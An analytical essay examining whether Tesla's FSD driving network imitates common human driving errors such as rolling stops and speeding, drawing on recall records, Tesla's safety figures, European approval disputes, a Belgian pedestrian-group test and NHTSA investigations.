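In February 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because an early version of FSD could drive through stop signs without halting. This was a deliberate function that let the car pass through a junction where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 miles per hour, if it detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and met some other conditions. Tesla removed the function with a software update. The engineers may have wanted the car to behave like other drivers, but the recall provides no evidence that a network had learned to roll through stop signs from recordings of human driving.

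Teaching a car to make full stops is harder when the network learns from recordings. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy has claimed that only 0.5% of people make a full stop. If so, each full stop would need more than 199 times the weight of each rolling stop for full stops to count more overall in training. Ordinary recordings would be nearly useless for teaching a car to stop fully, and Tesla would have to find the few drivers who do or ask its operators to demonstrate.

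Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities give some idea of the result. The car had to stop completely at stop signs, and a test counted as failed if the safety driver intervened. The car failed 191 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, or 7%. Of the 24 kinds of situation in the summary, only staying out of bus lanes had a higher failure rate. Most other failure rates were below 2%.

Rolling stops could explain some of these failures, but so could missed signs or poor yielding. The pass rate also depends on the safety driver's judgement. A safety driver who considers a very slow roll acceptable might count it as a pass, and the test would then miss an error common among drivers.

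### Whether the car drives better than its teachers

The theory of averaging predicts that a network trained on many drivers will make fewer slips than those drivers do. Tesla's figures from North America fit that prediction. Teslas using FSD triggered automatic emergency braking 74–84% less often per mile than Teslas driven manually with active safety features, and accelerated harshly 83–95% less often. They also had 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road.

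However, these figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the network. Owners decide when to switch the system on, and Tesla acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. The figures also measure the network together with a supervising human, and Tesla says the low collision rates are partly due to the driver's ability to take over. Even if the network made more errors than a person, it could still have a good record if the supervisor caught most of them.

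The European evidence is more limited. Tesla's engineering cars covered about a million miles with FSD and had no collisions attributable to it. At the collision rates for European owners, people driving manually over the same distance and mix of roads would have had about 0.8 minor collisions on average, with a 45% chance of having none.

Figures for Dutch customers, which the blog Live in the Future reproduces from Tesla, look better at first:

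| Road type | Distance with FSD | Collisions | Distance by hand | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 16.6 million km | 0 | 158.7 million km | 33 |
| Other roads | 7.0 million km | 3 | 152.9 million km | 109 |

Before adjusting for road type, FSD's collision rate was 3.5 times lower than that of manual driving. But 70% of the distance with FSD was on motorways, compared with 51% of the distance driven manually. Adjusting for this reduces the advantage to about 2.8 times. Off the motorways, where most of the shared habits discussed here occur, FSD had three collisions, while human drivers would have had about five over the same distance. If FSD were only as safe as human drivers on those roads, it would still have three or fewer collisions about 27% of the time.

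The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, which gave the system its first European approval in April 2026, did not rely only on Tesla's North American comparison. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW also compared European test vehicles using FSD with recent Teslas without it, and carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues* (newmobility.news, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Tesla gave European regulators misleading safety data.

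### Speeding with the traffic

Speeding is a better example of a shared deviation than a collision, because on many roads most drivers speed. Suppose five drivers on a road with a limit of 50 km/h travel at 48, 55, 57, 58 and 90 km/h. A policy that learned the median speed of 57 km/h would not be affected by how fast the reckless driver went, but it would still exceed the limit by 7 km/h.

Tesla asked European regulators for exemptions from the United Nations regulation on driver assistance. The fifth would let the car drive at an "appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic conditions", even above the speed limit the system has detected.

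To support the request, Tesla took 708 random samples from its European engineering cars. In every sample, the car was already above the detected speed limit, a function called "vision max speed" had raised its maximum speed, and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction. Tesla dropped the samples below 25 km/h, which left 680. In 668 of these (98%), the car was at or below the median speed of the surrounding traffic. In the other 12, it was slightly above the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle.

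This result comes only from samples in which the car was above the detected limit, so it doesn't measure how often that happens. The samples also leave out empty roads, where there is no traffic to match. If the only other vehicle is directly ahead in the same lane, the car can't drive faster than it for long. If the only other vehicle is stuck behind, that vehicle has to match the car's speed, so the car itself sets the median that Tesla compares it with.

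Tesla presents the function as a way to correct wrongly detected speed limits. That is reasonable, since a car that detects a limit of 50 on a road where everyone legally drives at 80 would be a hazard. But the samples compare the car's speed with the detected limit, not the real one, so they would look the same if the detected limit were correct and all the traffic were speeding. In that case, the 98% would measure how closely the car copies other drivers' speeding, much as a policy can score well on a test with new recordings by rolling through stop signs.

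### Arguments about matching other drivers

The safety argument for matching the speed of traffic is that differences in speed are dangerous. A car that keeps to 50 km/h while everyone else drives at 65 forces them to brake or overtake, and a driver coming up from behind may misjudge the gap. Tesla says that matching reduces the risk of driving much more slowly than surrounding vehicles.

This argument covers only traffic moving in the same direction. Pedestrians gain nothing when all the cars go equally fast. With a one-second reaction time and firm braking of 7 m/s², a car at 30 km/h stops in about 13 metres. If a child steps out 14 metres ahead of a car doing 44 km/h, the car still reaches the child at about 40 km/h. The case for matching traffic is therefore stronger on a motorway than on a residential street.

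The legal dispute concerns two functions described in Claims Journal (2026): "Contextual Max Speed", which adjusts to the flow of traffic, and "Speed Offset", which lets the driver choose a margin above the limit. The European Transport Safety Council considers the offset illegal under existing rules and called on EU governments to reject both functions (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026). Sweden's transport administration had already written to the responsible EU committee in April. It recommended a vote against approval as long as the car could exceed posted limits, according to Electrek's *Sweden tells EU to reject Tesla ‘FSD’ unless speeding is removed*.

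Other governments say the driver is responsible for the car's speed. Just Auto reports this position from Denmark and from an Estonian official who shared the worries about speeding. Holding the driver responsible settles who pays the fine, but not whether a manufacturer should be allowed to build a car that exceeds the limit. Tesla's request for an exemption suggests that it, too, thinks the current UN regulation doesn't permit the contextual function.

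The critics have partly succeeded. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November 2026 RDW approved a change that cuts the largest offset from 50% to 10%. On a road with a limit of 30 km/h, the driver can now set the car to at most 33 km/h instead of 45. According to UA.News' *Tesla limits driver-assistance speeding in Europe*, the offset also returns to zero each time the car starts, and other speed functions are off by default. At the same time, Tesla renamed the system in Europe to Tesla Assisted Driving.

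The EU committee may vote on 15 December 2026. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. Germany has said it will support approval, but France has said it won't authorise the system in its present form. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed in early December that Tesla had to make further changes first.

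Neither speed function is evidence that the network learned to speed from its training data. The driver chooses the offset. The contextual function responds to the traffic around the car at that moment, regardless of how people drove in the recordings. Its effect still resembles that of a shared error, because the car may speed if most nearby drivers are speeding.

### A Belgian test with several possible causes

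*Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, 2026) appeared on the car website Jalopnik in November 2026. The study it reports doesn't establish that Tesla's system imitates human drivers, although the headline suggests imitation. Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, conducted the study over three days in July and about 400 km, according to *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (The Straits Times, 2026).

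The car exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h zones tested, at an average of 44 km/h. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, adds that it displayed the wrong limit in 90% of the zones. It often showed 50 km/h moments after recognising a 30 km/h sign.

At least three causes could produce a speed of about 44 km/h. The car may have wrongly applied a limit of 50, which would put 44 within the limit it was using. It may have had the right limit of 30 but with the offset at its former maximum of 50%, which would allow up to 45. Or its network may have learned from drivers who ignore 30 km/h zones. The first explanation is the most likely because the car displayed the wrong limit. To test the third, the group would need to compare speeds in zones where the car showed the correct limit and the offset was zero.

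The car also tried to overtake cyclists on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids it, and the supervising driver had to stop it several times. It didn't show the correct speed limit on any of the six cycle streets tested. Imitation could explain the overtaking even if no human driver made a mistake. Overtaking a cyclist is often right on an ordinary street. If the network can't distinguish cycle streets from ordinary ones, it treats recordings from both alike, and the most common action in them may well be to overtake. Johanna.be concludes, more cautiously, that the car doesn't recognise the rules of cycle streets.

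A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which approved FSD, told Reuters that FSD is a learning system that takes in new information. Whether the problem will go away depends on its cause. Better maps or sign recognition could fix a misread speed limit, but more recordings of the same drivers wouldn't fix a habit the car had copied from them.

### American investigations into traffic violations

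In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries, and covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. Most of the reports describe cars that drove through red lights or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic.

NHTSA doesn't attribute these violations to imitation, and the details give little reason to. Hardly any drivers turn into oncoming traffic, so a policy that took their most common action wouldn't either. In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car came to a complete stop and then set off while the light was still red, which looks more like a misread signal than a copied habit. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action. An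 error that recurs at one junction is systematic, but it can come from the driving system itself rather than from the drivers it learned from.

In December 2025, NHTSA told Tesla that it now had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from companies and 4 media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the violation. Tesla has to state how the system classified the signals and signs, whether the classification was right, whether it conflicted with the system's map, and what manoeuvre the system planned. The answers could show which cars misread a red light and which recognised it but drove on. Only the second group would raise the question of what the cars had learned from the training data. The inquiry was still active in April 2026, according to ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*.

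On 9 October 2026, NHTSA confirmed that it was reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in school zones. AutoSpies reports that the petition was based on one complaint and three social media reports, and that the agency had not yet decided whether to open a full investigation.

In a 100-day road test of FSD described by the University of Queensland (2026), the system had trouble with school-zone speed limits that apply only at certain hours. It may have copied human drivers, who also speed in school zones, but such limits are also hard for a machine to read. The car also weaved from side to side almost every time it approached a small bridge, which it can't have learned from local drivers, who cross the bridge easily.
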